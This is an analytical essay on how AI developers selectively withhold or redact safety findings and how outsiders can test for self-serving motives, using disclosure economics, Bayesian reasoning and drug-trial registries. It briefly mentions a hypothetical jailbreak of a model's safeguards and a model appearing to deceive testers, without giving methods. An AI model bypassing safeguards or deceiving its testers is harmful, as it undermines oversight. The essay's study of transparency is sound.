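# Selective Withholding of Good and Bad AI Safety News: Tests for Self-Serving Motives

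## What it means to withhold good or bad safety news selectively

Companies that develop advanced AI test their systems for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, record incidents, and estimate how much harm the systems could do. They publish some of this information and withhold the rest. Withholding is selective when the choice depends on whether the news would calm or alarm the public, or help or hurt the company. Companies that explain why they withhold information often say that doing so protects others, and sometimes they are right. Outsiders have to judge the explanation without seeing the withheld material.

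Suppose a company runs two tests on a new model before release. In the first, testers ask for help making a dangerous pathogen, and the model refuses every time. In the second, they ask for help breaking into a power company's network, and after a few hours they find wording that gets the model to help. The company publishes the first result but withholds the second, explaining that a report would teach criminals how to misuse the model.

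If a company withholds the record of a successful attack on a safeguard and says that publishing it would be dangerous, we can't infer much about its motive from that alone. The explanation may well be true, because such a record is close to a set of instructions. But a company that simply did not want its customers to know about the attack would give the same explanation, and a single transcript can give a company both motives. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that detailed test transcripts might reveal hazardous information, while *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers may be reluctant to release stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards.

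### Findings, and the ways to keep them back

A finding is a piece of evidence that a company holds about the safety of an AI system, such as a result, an incident or an estimate. A company withholds a finding by not publishing it, cutting it from a published document, or delaying its publication.

Withholding is hardest to detect when a company simply doesn't publish its work. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites his remark alongside similar accounts from other current and former employees.

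Redaction, the removal of a passage from a document that is otherwise public, at least lets readers see that something is missing. The contents list of the February 2026 risk report from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has an entry that reads only "Appendix redacted". *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the evaluation group METR, mentions five passages that its reviewers could read but the public could not. A company can also choose how much to redact. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic blacked out one incident entirely in its August 2026 risk report. The company had asked Claude to check the draft for excessive redaction, and Claude's published review concluded that the report could have included an abstracted account of the incident.

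Delaying a finding can have much the same effect as withholding it, because a finding about a model that will be obsolete within the year loses most of its use if it arrives late. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, former researchers told the newspaper that the company had grown wary of papers that might help competitors or reflect badly on its Gemini models.

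A company that doesn't report a safety problem may not know about it, and so may not be withholding anything. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted that by the company's own account an incident of April 2026 went undetected for roughly three months. During those months Anthropic had no finding to withhold, even if its monitoring was inadequate. Published counts call for the same caution. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 4 of 13 companies evaluate risks before release and report the results at release. Some of the other nine may be withholding bad results, and some may never have run the tests.

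Outside evaluators do not necessarily prevent selective withholding, since the developer may control what they publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on whether they commit to let external reports be published independently and without suppression, and all 12 scored zero. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that developers face less legal and reputational risk if evaluators report only in private, and so may be more willing to let them in. The public learns nothing from private reports, so as a compromise, evaluators could announce that a review took place, with its purpose and dates, but leave out their findings.

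### What the news says and whom it helps

A finding is alarming if it indicates that risk is higher than the public would otherwise think, and reassuring if it indicates that risk is lower. Whether publishing it would help the company is a separate question, although companies often do want to hide alarming findings. A finding is favourable if publishing it would help the company and unfavourable if publishing it would hurt the company.

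Safety news can be alarming but commercially useful to a company, or reassuring but commercially unwelcome. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts cigarette makers, who responded to unfavorable findings by calling for more research, with AI companies, who he says flood public debate with potential future risks. Even if his argument is only partly right, a statement like "Our model is so capable that we hesitate to release it" is both alarming and good advertising. A test showing that a model is too weak to help an attacker is reassuring about safety but unhelpful for sales.

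Material is hazardous if publishing it would help someone cause harm, and merely embarrassing if publishing it would hurt only the company. The failed test in the example contains both kinds. The wording that broke the safeguard is hazardous. The fact that testers broke it within hours mostly hurts the company's reputation, though it may also encourage attackers to try the model. It therefore matters a great deal whether the company could have removed the wording and published the rest, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* suggests for sensitive details that are not core to the results.

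### The reasons that companies give

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company means to handle catastrophic risks, lists four grounds for redacting a risk report: legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The list is expressly open-ended and, as one would expect, does not include embarrassment. The company promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, though "in many cases this will necessarily be very high-level". Across the industry, five reasons for withholding safety findings matter most.

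The misuse reason rests on the idea of an information hazard, which Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be hazardous. So can a general idea or renewed attention to published information, because an adversary has many options to search through and public discussion may point to the best ones.

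Bostrom's catalogue, however, goes well beyond weapons. It includes intellectual property hazards, competitiveness hazards and embarrassment hazards, which cover reputational damage from disclosing embarrassing facts. On this usage, a company that hides a failed test to protect its brand can truthfully say it is managing an information hazard. In *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected to the term's breadth for a different reason. He would keep "infohazard" for things the hearer would rather not hear, like the ending of a novel. He settled on "exfohazard" for knowledge that may benefit each person who has it but endangers society if many do, such as a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. One reader replied that people in biodefence already use "infohazard" in Bostrom's sense and should keep it. *Can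 knowledge hurt you?* applies even the new term to ordinary secrets, such as corporate trade secrets.

For judging a company's motives, who would suffer the harm matters more than the label, but that can be hard to determine. Conjecture, an AI company that published its internal infohazard policy in 2022, gave as an example any information that speeds the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Such information is also worth money to a rival, so a sincere safety rule and a rule for guarding trade secrets would cover many of the same documents. Outsiders can still examine a claim of hazard. Nonlinear, a charity incubator that summarized the literature, passes on two questions to ask, which are how large an effect the information could have and how many people already know it or soon will. If the effect is large and the knowledge is rare,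 there is a case for restriction, though the holder can still release a harmless part or share the whole with a few people who need it.

A second reason is fear of public panic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an "online panic" that broke out in September 2026, when millions of people learned that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. A company could cite this episode as grounds for keeping its own estimates private. The episode is evidence that these numbers frighten people, but it doesn't show that people are better off without them. Fear of panic is also a convenient reason, because it applies only to alarming findings.

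Companies also cite security as a reason to withhold information. When Anthropic described its planned defences against theft and sabotage in October 2024, it wrote that it had balanced transparency against "the imperative to protect sensitive security details". This reason is strongest for withholding the layout of a defence, which would help attackers. It is weaker for withholding the fact that an old defence failed and the company has since replaced it.

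Protecting trade secrets is the most openly self-interested reason to withhold information. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores companies on disclosure, Anthropic says it withholds information about training data to protect its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Keeping information from competitors can also serve the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* observes that if a developer reveals how much computing power it gives to its internal models, competitors may respond by racing.

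Finally, a company may say that a result is not yet confirmed. If a model appears to deceive its testers in a single experiment, for example, researchers may want to repeat the experiment before they alarm anyone. *On closed-door AI safety research* accepts this as a legitimate reason to withhold a finding for a short period, partly so that people do not learn to ignore later warnings. Once the researchers have repeated the experiment, or have had ample time to, the company needs a different reason to keep withholding the result.

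Much unpublished work is not withheld for any such reason. The same essay suggests that most unpublished research probably stays internal because writing it up takes time and many results are only modestly interesting. It also quotes a former OpenAI policy researcher who found it much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution. That kind of filter disproportionately holds back bad news, even if nobody orders it withheld.

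### Honest reason, pretext and rationalization

If managers at the company with the failed test withheld the report because they feared misuse, and would also have withheld an equally dangerous report that made the company look good, then their stated reason is honest, even if the decision also suited the company.

Or the managers may have feared lost sales and cited misuse because it sounded better. That would be a pretext, a reason people give while knowing it is not the real one.

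Selective withholding can also result from rationalization. The managers want the report to stay private, so they look for dangers in publishing it, find some, and sincerely believe that those dangers are why they withheld it. They would have looked less hard if the test had gone well, so the company's interest decided the outcome even though nobody lied.

People in a company may also support withholding the same finding for different reasons. A researcher may recommend it out of fear of misuse, and a lawyer may agree out of fear of lawsuits, but the press office may then give only the researcher's reason. From outside, pretext and rationalization can leave the same record of decisions. That record can show that self-interest shaped what the company disclosed, but showing that someone lied would usually require internal messages or testimony.

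### Why a pattern reveals more than one decision

Bostrom himself cautioned that policies to restrict information have often served special interests, and that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical. To judge how much a given silence should count, they can use a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the silence is under one explanation than under another. Multiplying the prior odds between the two explanations by this ratio gives the new odds.

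Suppose an honest company, concerned only about misuse, would withhold a failed test like the one above 80% of the time, and a self-serving company would do so 90% of the time. (These numbers are invented; what an honest company would really do is a question for theories of disclosure.) One withheld failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. Someone who started at even odds should raise the probability that the company is self-serving only from 50% to 53%.

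Now let the company decide on four reports, two on failed tests and two on passed ones, all containing attack methods of equal use to a criminal. It withholds both failures and publishes both passes. The honest company would publish any report this hazardous only 20% of the time, whatever the result. The self-serving company would publish a pass 80% of the time, because passes flatter it. If the four decisions are independent, the likelihood ratio is

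(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 20,

and even odds become a 95% chance that the company is self-serving. Perhaps surprisingly, the withheld failures contribute almost nothing to this. The published passes do the work, each with a ratio of 4, because they show the company ignoring its own reason when the news was good.

The result depends on the assumption that the reports were equally hazardous. A report of a passed test often contains no working attack, so an honest company would have less reason to withhold it. If the honest company would publish passes 70% of the time, the ratio drops from 20 to about 1.7. The result also assumes that the cases were decided independently. If one manager settled all four in a single meeting, they may amount to little more than one decision. Outsiders also rarely see every case. Nonlinear relays a similar complaint about famous attempts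 at censorship that backfired, where "we can see the numerator, but not the denominator", because people don't hear about the attempts that worked.

An outsider can test for such a pattern in three ways. The first is to compare how often a company withholds reassuring and alarming findings of similar hazard. The second is to check whether the company applies its stated reason for withholding to every finding that the reason covers, including those it would like to publish. The third is an outcome test, in which the outsider looks at withheld material that has since become public and judges whether it could have helped anyone do harm or merely embarrassed the company.

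## What record an honest firm would leave

An honest company could withhold about half of its alarming findings and only a quarter of its reassuring ones, because alarming findings more often contain dangerous detail, such as a working attack. An outsider who finds this record therefore can't conclude from it alone that the company is biased.

Even critics of secrecy accept some of this difference. *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that companies may hoard safety research for commercial gain, but it also says that details of successful attacks on capable released models should stay private. Reassuring findings can be hazardous too, though probably less often. A report that a safeguard works may help people get around it by explaining how it works.

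### A gap without bias

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has 50 alarming findings and 50 reassuring ones, and considers only hazard when deciding which to withhold. It withholds 80% of its hazardous findings and 10% of its harmless ones, whether they are alarming or reassuring. The 10% allows for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of time to write up results.

| Kind of finding | Number | Withheld |
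|---|---|---|
| Alarming and hazardous | 30 | 24 |
| Alarming and harmless | 20 | 2 |
| Reassuring and hazardous | 10 | 8 |
| Reassuring and harmless | 40 | 4 |

The company withholds 26 of its 50 alarming findings (52%) and 12 of its 50 reassuring ones (24%). This 28-percentage-point gap exists even though nobody at the company considered whether a finding was alarming.

The size of the gap depends on two things, which are how strongly the company responds to hazard and how unevenly hazard is spread:

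gap = (0.8 − 0.1) × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.28

The first bracket is the difference between the company's withholding rates for hazardous and harmless findings. The second is the difference between the hazardous shares of its alarming and reassuring findings. A company that followed the rule perfectly would withhold every hazardous finding and no harmless one, and its gap would be 40 points. So a company that applies an honest rule more strictly can look more biased.

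A company that ignores hazard and simply dislikes alarming news will leave about the same totals as the honest company if it withholds 52% of its alarming findings and 24% of its reassuring ones, chosen at random within each group. Someone who sees only the totals can't tell the two apart. But the honest company withholds 2 of its 20 harmless alarming findings, while the biased one withholds about 10.

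Honest withholding also distorts what the public sees. The honest company publishes 62 findings, of which 24 are alarming and 38 reassuring. A reader who took these as a fair sample would think 39% of all the company's findings were alarming, when the true figure is 50%.

### What a self-serving company would publish

A self-serving company publishes a finding only when doing so leaves it better off. If readers expect such a company to publish its favourable findings and hide the rest, they will treat silence as bad news, and staying silent will then hurt the company.

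*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the problem using boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or something vague like "at least three", but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by saying so. If the seller says "at least six", there must be exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers therefore assume the lowest number consistent with what the seller says, so the seller does best to state the true number.

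The same thing happens if readers start out trusting. Suppose a company has one finding, graded from 0 (very unfavourable) to 100 (very favourable), with every grade equally likely. At first, readers assume that a silent company has an average finding, graded 50, so every company with a better one publishes. The companies still silent have grades between 0 and 50, so readers learn to expect 25, and companies with grades above 25 publish too. The expected grade falls to 12.5, then to about 6, and so on until only a company with a grade of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling.

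*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misstate them. Because the salesman can always tell everything, whatever he reports must leave the buyer with at least as good an opinion of the product as the full truth would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, and so could overrate the product in some cases only by underrating it in others. Since the buyer never underrates it, the buyer can't overrate it either, and the salesman's reports must reveal everything that matters to the purchase. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

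An AI company that publishes its own failed tests may be honest, or it may be self-serving and publish them because readers would otherwise assume something worse. Publishing bad news is therefore better evidence of good character when the company could have hidden it with little harm to itself.

Unravelling only works for statements that readers can check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can confirm, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor. "Our safeguards are robust" is more like the boast, while "Testers broke the safeguard in 3 of 200 attempts" is closer to the diamond's weight, provided somebody outside the company can inspect the records.

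Grossman argued that a guarantee can take the place of disclosure when quality is too hard to describe or verify. It is hard to prove that a car is well built but easy to see that it has broken down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns. Buyers who dislike risk will take anything less than a full warranty as a sign that the seller is trying to mislead them. An AI company that really can't publish a dangerous test could likewise accept liability for the kind of harm the test was about. This would be less convincing for catastrophes, because the damage could easily exceed everything the company owns.

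Milgrom also considered the case where the buyer can take in only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. If an AI company runs 40 comparable tests and describes ten in a short summary, a careful reader should assume that the other 30 went no better than the weakest of the ten. This holds even if the company had a good reason to keep the summary short, because it still has an interest in choosing its best results.

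### Why unravelling stops short

In practice, companies do keep bad news to themselves, and one explanation is that publishing has a cost. Robert Verrecchia proved in 1983 that when disclosure has a fixed cost, a company publishes only findings above some threshold, and the threshold rises with the cost (summarized in Richarson, 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*).

The graded findings show why. Suppose that publishing lowers the company's payoff by 10 points. If it withholds every grade below 20, readers will expect a silent company's grade to average 10. A company with a grade of 20 gets 20 − 10 = 10 by publishing and 10 by staying silent, so it has no reason to prefer either. Only companies with better findings publish. If publishing lowers the payoff by 20 points instead, the threshold doubles to 40. Readers are no longer sure that a silent company has terrible news, because its news may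 just not have been good enough to justify publishing.

A self-serving company can therefore benefit from a stated reason for secrecy, even a false one, as long as people believe it. Suppose the company would lose nothing by publishing, but readers believe it would lose 20 points. They will treat its silence as a grade of 20, so it can safely withhold every finding graded below that.

A company can also have self-serving reasons to keep favourable findings private. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that a company might hide a good safety technique to keep its reputation as "the only safe lab", or to avoid criticism for not using an expensive technique it had discovered. The essay cites a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, who interviewed people in the autonomous vehicle industry and found that companies withheld crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive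 advantage. A self-serving company may therefore withhold a lot of good news as well as bad, so an outsider who finds no asymmetry between the two can't conclude that the company is honest.

A self-serving company may also weigh hazard, since publishing a working attack could bring lawsuits. If it loses 10 points by publishing a harmless finding and 30 by publishing a hazardous one, and readers can tell which kind it has withheld, it will withhold harmless findings graded below 20 and hazardous findings graded below 60. Like an honest company, it withholds hazardous findings more often. But it still publishes the hazardous findings that make it look best, and it withholds all the harmless ones that would make it look worst. Among equally hazardous findings, an honest company's decisions wouldn't depend on the grade.

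Unravelling can also stop when readers don't know whether the company has any news. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price if released but wouldn't affect the firm's later earnings. A cost to the business can't explain this withholding, and economists have since built on the idea that a silent manager may not know anything. The public often doesn't know whether an AI company has run a particular test, whereas buyers of apples know that the seller has counted them.

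Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company has a finding, and that publishing it would be free. A company without a finding has to stay silent, and readers would on average expect a grade of 50 from it. This raises the average for silent companies, and those with bad findings can hide among them. The threshold is the grade at which publishing does exactly as much for the company as being taken for an average silent one. It falls as readers become surer that the company knows something:

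| Chance that the company has a finding | Grades it withholds | Share of silent companies that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 41 | 29% |
| 90% | below 24 | 68% |
| 99% | below 9 | 90% |

In the first row, most silent companies are hiding nothing. In the last, nearly all of them are hiding findings, and those findings are very bad because companies with moderately bad ones now prefer to publish. Even a 1% chance that a company has no findings is enough to let companies with the worst findings stay silent.

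Outsiders can therefore get more disclosure by learning which tests a company has run, even if they don't learn the results. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye modelled investors who may find out whether a firm has received information, and showed that the threshold for disclosure falls steadily as they become more likely to find out. This is a reason to let evaluators announce that a review took place even when they can't publish their findings. It also means that a company benefits from being vague about its testing, and may prefer not to run a test if people would know that it had.

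Costs and ignorance lead to the same broad pattern, in which managers disclose only sufficiently favourable news. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) found this equilibrium for both in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, which models a stock market where investors have some information of their own. An outsider who sees a company publish good results and keep quiet about others therefore can't tell from this whether costs or ignorance is the reason.

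### Whether people distrust silence enough

All of this assumes that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a simple laboratory game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback.

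The experimenters also asked senders and receivers what they believed. How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Senders kept quiet because they correctly expected receivers not to penalize them for it. Receivers acted in line with their own stated beliefs, so they seem to have gone wrong in interpreting silence.

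In the graded example, the company can withhold its worst findings even if only some readers trust its silence. Suppose that publishing is free and everyone knows the company has a finding, but half of the readers take silence to mean an average grade of 50, while the other half reason correctly. If the company cares about the average opinion, it will withhold every finding graded below 33. If all readers were fully sceptical, it would have to publish everything.

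The game is much simpler than the choices AI companies face, and people who study these companies for a living may be more suspicious than the receivers were. But the finding about feedback is worrying because the public seldom learns what an AI company withheld, and when it does, it may be years later. People therefore have few chances to discover whether they were too trusting or too suspicious. Corporate managers, who tend to delay bad news, seem to rely on similar trust from investors.

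### How to update on chosen facts

Readers also have to decide how to interpret the findings a company does publish. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, considers a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer must say only true things but can omit inconvenient facts. Each stated fact is real evidence, yet with enough facts to choose from, the arguer could seemingly make a listener believe anything.

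Yudkowsky argues that a listener should take into account how the speaker chose what to say, because the same true statement can support opposite conclusions under different selection rules. He illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever happened, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, bringing them to 8 to 1. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

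Suppose a model with good safeguards passes each safety test two thirds of the time and a model with poor ones passes a third of the time. A company announces that its model passed three tests and mentions no others. It may have chosen three tests in advance and reported them all, or it may have run ten and reported only the passes.

A reader who thinks these two rules equally likely has to add up the ways in which the announcement could have come about. With three tests fixed in advance, the chance of three passes is 30% for a good model and 4% for a poor one. With ten tests, the chance of exactly three passes is about 2% for a good model and 26% for a poor one. The likelihood ratio in favour of good safeguards is therefore

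(0.296 + 0.016) / (0.037 + 0.260) ≈ 1.05,

which means that the announcement is worth almost nothing. It would be worth a lot if the company had named its three tests before running them.

Readers can also learn from where a company's report stops. In the comments on the essay, Yudkowsky says that a listener's confidence should rise with each point the clever arguer makes, then drop sharply when the arguer concludes, because no more points are coming. If a company usually reports on eight kinds of dangerous ability and its latest report covers five, readers should lower their opinion of the model when they reach the end, even if all five results were good.

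The fact that a company selected its evidence does not justify ignoring it. Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss any argument one dislikes. People who find a contrary argument annoying usually know their own side's best points already, so they have no reason to assume that more evidence exists in their favour. An AI critic who has followed a company for years should still take a favourable test result seriously if it is new and checkable.

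Courts deal with selective evidence by hearing two opposed sides, each with a motive to present what the other leaves out. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as one curious investigator when a question has only two possible answers, and less well for more complicated questions. Unpublished safety findings add another problem because only one side has the evidence. A critic can point out that a company's report is selective but usually can't supply the missing results.

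### What silence says about facts and about motives

When a company withholds a finding, an outsider may want to know what the finding was and why the company withheld it. The company's silence can be good evidence about one of these questions without helping to answer the other.

The honest company in the table withheld 38 findings, of which 26 were alarming. An outsider should think a particular finding 50% likely to be alarming before learning that it was withheld, and 68% likely afterwards. The outsider therefore has good reason to worry more about the model. But the company chose what to withhold based only on hazard, and a biased company could have left the same totals, so the outsider has no reason to think worse of its motives.

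Conversely, if a company refuses for years to publish detailed attacks on its own models, then publishes one because it makes a competitor look bad, it reveals something about its motives but not much about what it has withheld. The withheld findings may be quite mild. In the example where publishing carries a 10-point penalty, a self-serving company withholds a finding graded 19 as readily as one graded 2.

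Which question matters more depends on what the outsider has to decide. A hospital deciding whether to use a model mainly needs to know how risky the model is. Even if it trusts the company completely, it should allow for alarming findings that it can't see. A regulator deciding whether to accept the company's redactions next year needs to know how the company chooses what to withhold.

In Grossman's and Milgrom's arguments, a sceptical buyer infers bad news from a seller's silence because the seller is self-interested and could have disclosed at no cost. An outsider who reasons this way about an AI company, and then cites the inferred bad news as proof that the company is self-interested, is arguing in a circle. The inference of bad news would also often be wrong for the honest company, since 12 of its 38 withheld findings were reassuring. To learn about motive, the outsider needs independent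 evidence of how hazardous and how unfavourable the withheld findings were.

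## Listing the findings and deciding whom each one favours

To work out what share of its alarming findings a company withholds, outsiders need to know how many it has in total, published and unpublished. A company that has published 20 may have withheld two more, or 200. The total is hard to get because nobody outside the company has heard of the unpublished ones.

Reading everything a company publishes doesn't solve this. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared safety papers from five AI companies and six American universities. About 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems of AI in use, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical advice, against 6% of university papers. The researchers suspect that companies have economic and reputational reasons to underplay such problems. But the companies may have done little work on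 them. The universities, which had no product to protect, devoted only a slightly larger share of their papers to these problems.

### What a register makes possible

The best denominator is a register that lists every study before its results are known. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps one for drug trials. A company seeking approval for a drug must register every trial it intends to use in its application and say in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. It must then report the results using those methods and submit the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse. The FDA therefore has records of even disappointing trials that are never published in a journal.

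Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used these files to check the published record on 12 antidepressants. They found 74 trials in the FDA's reviews and looked for a journal article on each. If they found none through databases and reference lists, they contacted the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter with a deadline. They counted a trial as unpublished only after taking these steps.

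| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that judgment | Published as positive against that judgment | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, journals never published 22 and presented 11 as positive. A doctor who read the journals would have found 51 trials, 94% of them positive. The drugs' average advantage over placebo also looked 32% larger in the journals than in the full data.

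In each of the 11 misleading articles, the drug had failed on the outcome the company had named in advance, and the article presented a better result as the main one. Nine of the articles left out the failed outcome. Someone who counted only missing trials would have overlooked these 11, a third of the trials the public record hid or misrepresented. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* found ten such cases in a larger set of 105 trials and notes that without the FDA's reviews nobody could have known that these trials had failed.

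A record of an AI company's findings needs a category for those the company published in more reassuring terms than the evidence supports. According to The Next Web, Claude criticised one section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report for this when it reviewed the report, and Anthropic published the criticism.

Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bias came from researchers and sponsors not submitting negative trials or from journals rejecting them. When an AI company publishes on its own website, journal rejection can't explain why a finding is missing.

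Even this register is incomplete. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, which used FDA files for six antidepressants, reports that the public files lacked the average improvement for nine trials, all of which had failed to show a significant benefit. The files also omit trials that companies ran after approval.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up on four newer drugs, found less bias. All 15 positive trials were published in line with the FDA's judgment, as were 7 of the 15 others (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs). The 11% is 4 of 37 trials, whereas the original study counted 3 of 36 as openly reported. Turner and colleagues give much of the credit for the improvement to new registration rules, though they think lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought it about anyway.

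AI safety has no comparable register. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls registration in advance "virtually non-existent" in the field. Some researchers have proposed first steps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, asks developers whether they registered in advance which results would change their conclusion, either publicly or with a credible third party. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether a public or timestamped plan existed before developers finished building the test.

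A company that wants to keep its plan secret could publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the plan. Nobody can reconstruct the plan from the code, but anyone who later sees the plan can check that the company hasn't changed it. Voluntary registers have their own bias, though, because a company can leave out the tests it expects to go badly. It could also register many plans and reveal only the convenient ones, unless outsiders count the codes.

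### A count without the results

Outsiders can sometimes count unpublished results without a register. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, did so for Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score and rank the models. Between January and March 2025 the researchers collected about 5,800 contests and worked out which companies had entered unreleased models. They traced 27 to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. Meta had 43 in total, including those on a separate leaderboard for vision models.

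The site published scores only for models that companies released, so a company could test many variants and release whichever scored best. This raises the published score even if the variants are equally good, because some score higher by chance. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

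Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that this difference was within the margin of error. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for. It estimated that a company testing 50 variants would gain about 11 points, and that the gain would fade as new votes came in. The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed with Arena's first response on social media because he thought it skipped the main point, that companies could pick the best of dozens of scores and leave the rest unpublished.

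Even if Arena is right about the size of the gain, companies did leave many results unpublished. But Singh and colleagues never saw the hidden variants' scores, so they could count the variants without knowing how many had scored badly. Their count was probably also too low. They found four private variants from Cohere, which employed most of them and had its own models on the leaderboard. Arena counted nine, though it included vision models and a somewhat longer period.

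These scores measure how much users like a model and are weak evidence about its safety. The case is still useful because nobody could use a low score to hurt anyone, so fear of misuse can't explain why the scores stayed private. There may be an ordinary explanation, though, since developers often need to test several candidate models before choosing one.

### Redactions, lawsuits and leaks

A reviewer who can compare the private and public versions of a document can list everything the company cut. METR had both versions for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and found that the cuts were fairly small, concerned matters such as how Anthropic trains its models and filters its data, and were all marked in the public text. Such a comparison can't reveal findings that staff also left out of the private version, perhaps because they knew outsiders would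 read it.

A reviewer can also tell the public how much a redaction matters without revealing its contents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, said that apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. But reviewers who hope to be invited back have a reason to soften such statements, and a company that expects a harsh one may not invite them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators keep editorial control, so that a company can't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

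Courts can force a company to hand over internal documents in a lawsuit, a process known as discovery. This is one of the few ways to learn what managers said to each other about a finding. But plaintiffs look for evidence of the harm they are suing over, so the documents they obtain will contain a larger share of alarming and unfavourable findings than the company's files as a whole.

Leaks have a similar bias, because people seldom risk their jobs to reveal that a safeguard works. Suppose a company has 50 alarming findings and 50 reassuring ones, and withholds 20 of each. Ten of the withheld alarming findings leak, but only two of the reassuring ones. An outsider who adds the leaks to the published findings will think the company withheld 10 of 40 alarming findings (25%) and 2 of 32 reassuring ones (6%). The company will seem to have withheld alarming findings four times as often, even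 though it withheld both kinds at the same rate.

When a company voluntarily discloses old findings, the opposite bias is more likely, because the company can wait until it has fixed the problem or retired the model. The list should therefore say how each finding became known. If the same pattern appears in leaks and in a reviewer's list of redactions, the way the information got out is much less likely to explain it.

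### Coding each finding

Once outsiders have a list, they need to classify, or code, every finding on it in the same way.

| What to record | How to code it |
|---|---|
| Risk content | Alarming, reassuring or neither, compared with what the public believed when the company obtained the finding |
| Hazard | How much publication would help someone cause harm, and whether the company could have removed the dangerous part |
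| Effect on the company | Favourable, unfavourable or unclear, judged separately for customers, investors and regulators |
| Stated reason | The company's own words, and whether it gave them before or after someone asked |
| Delay | The time between obtaining the finding and publishing it |

Before they start, coders should decide whether one test that a company runs on 40 versions of a model counts as one finding or 40. They should also decide how long a result must go unpublished before it counts as delayed, perhaps six months, because a company that has had a result for two weeks may still be checking it.

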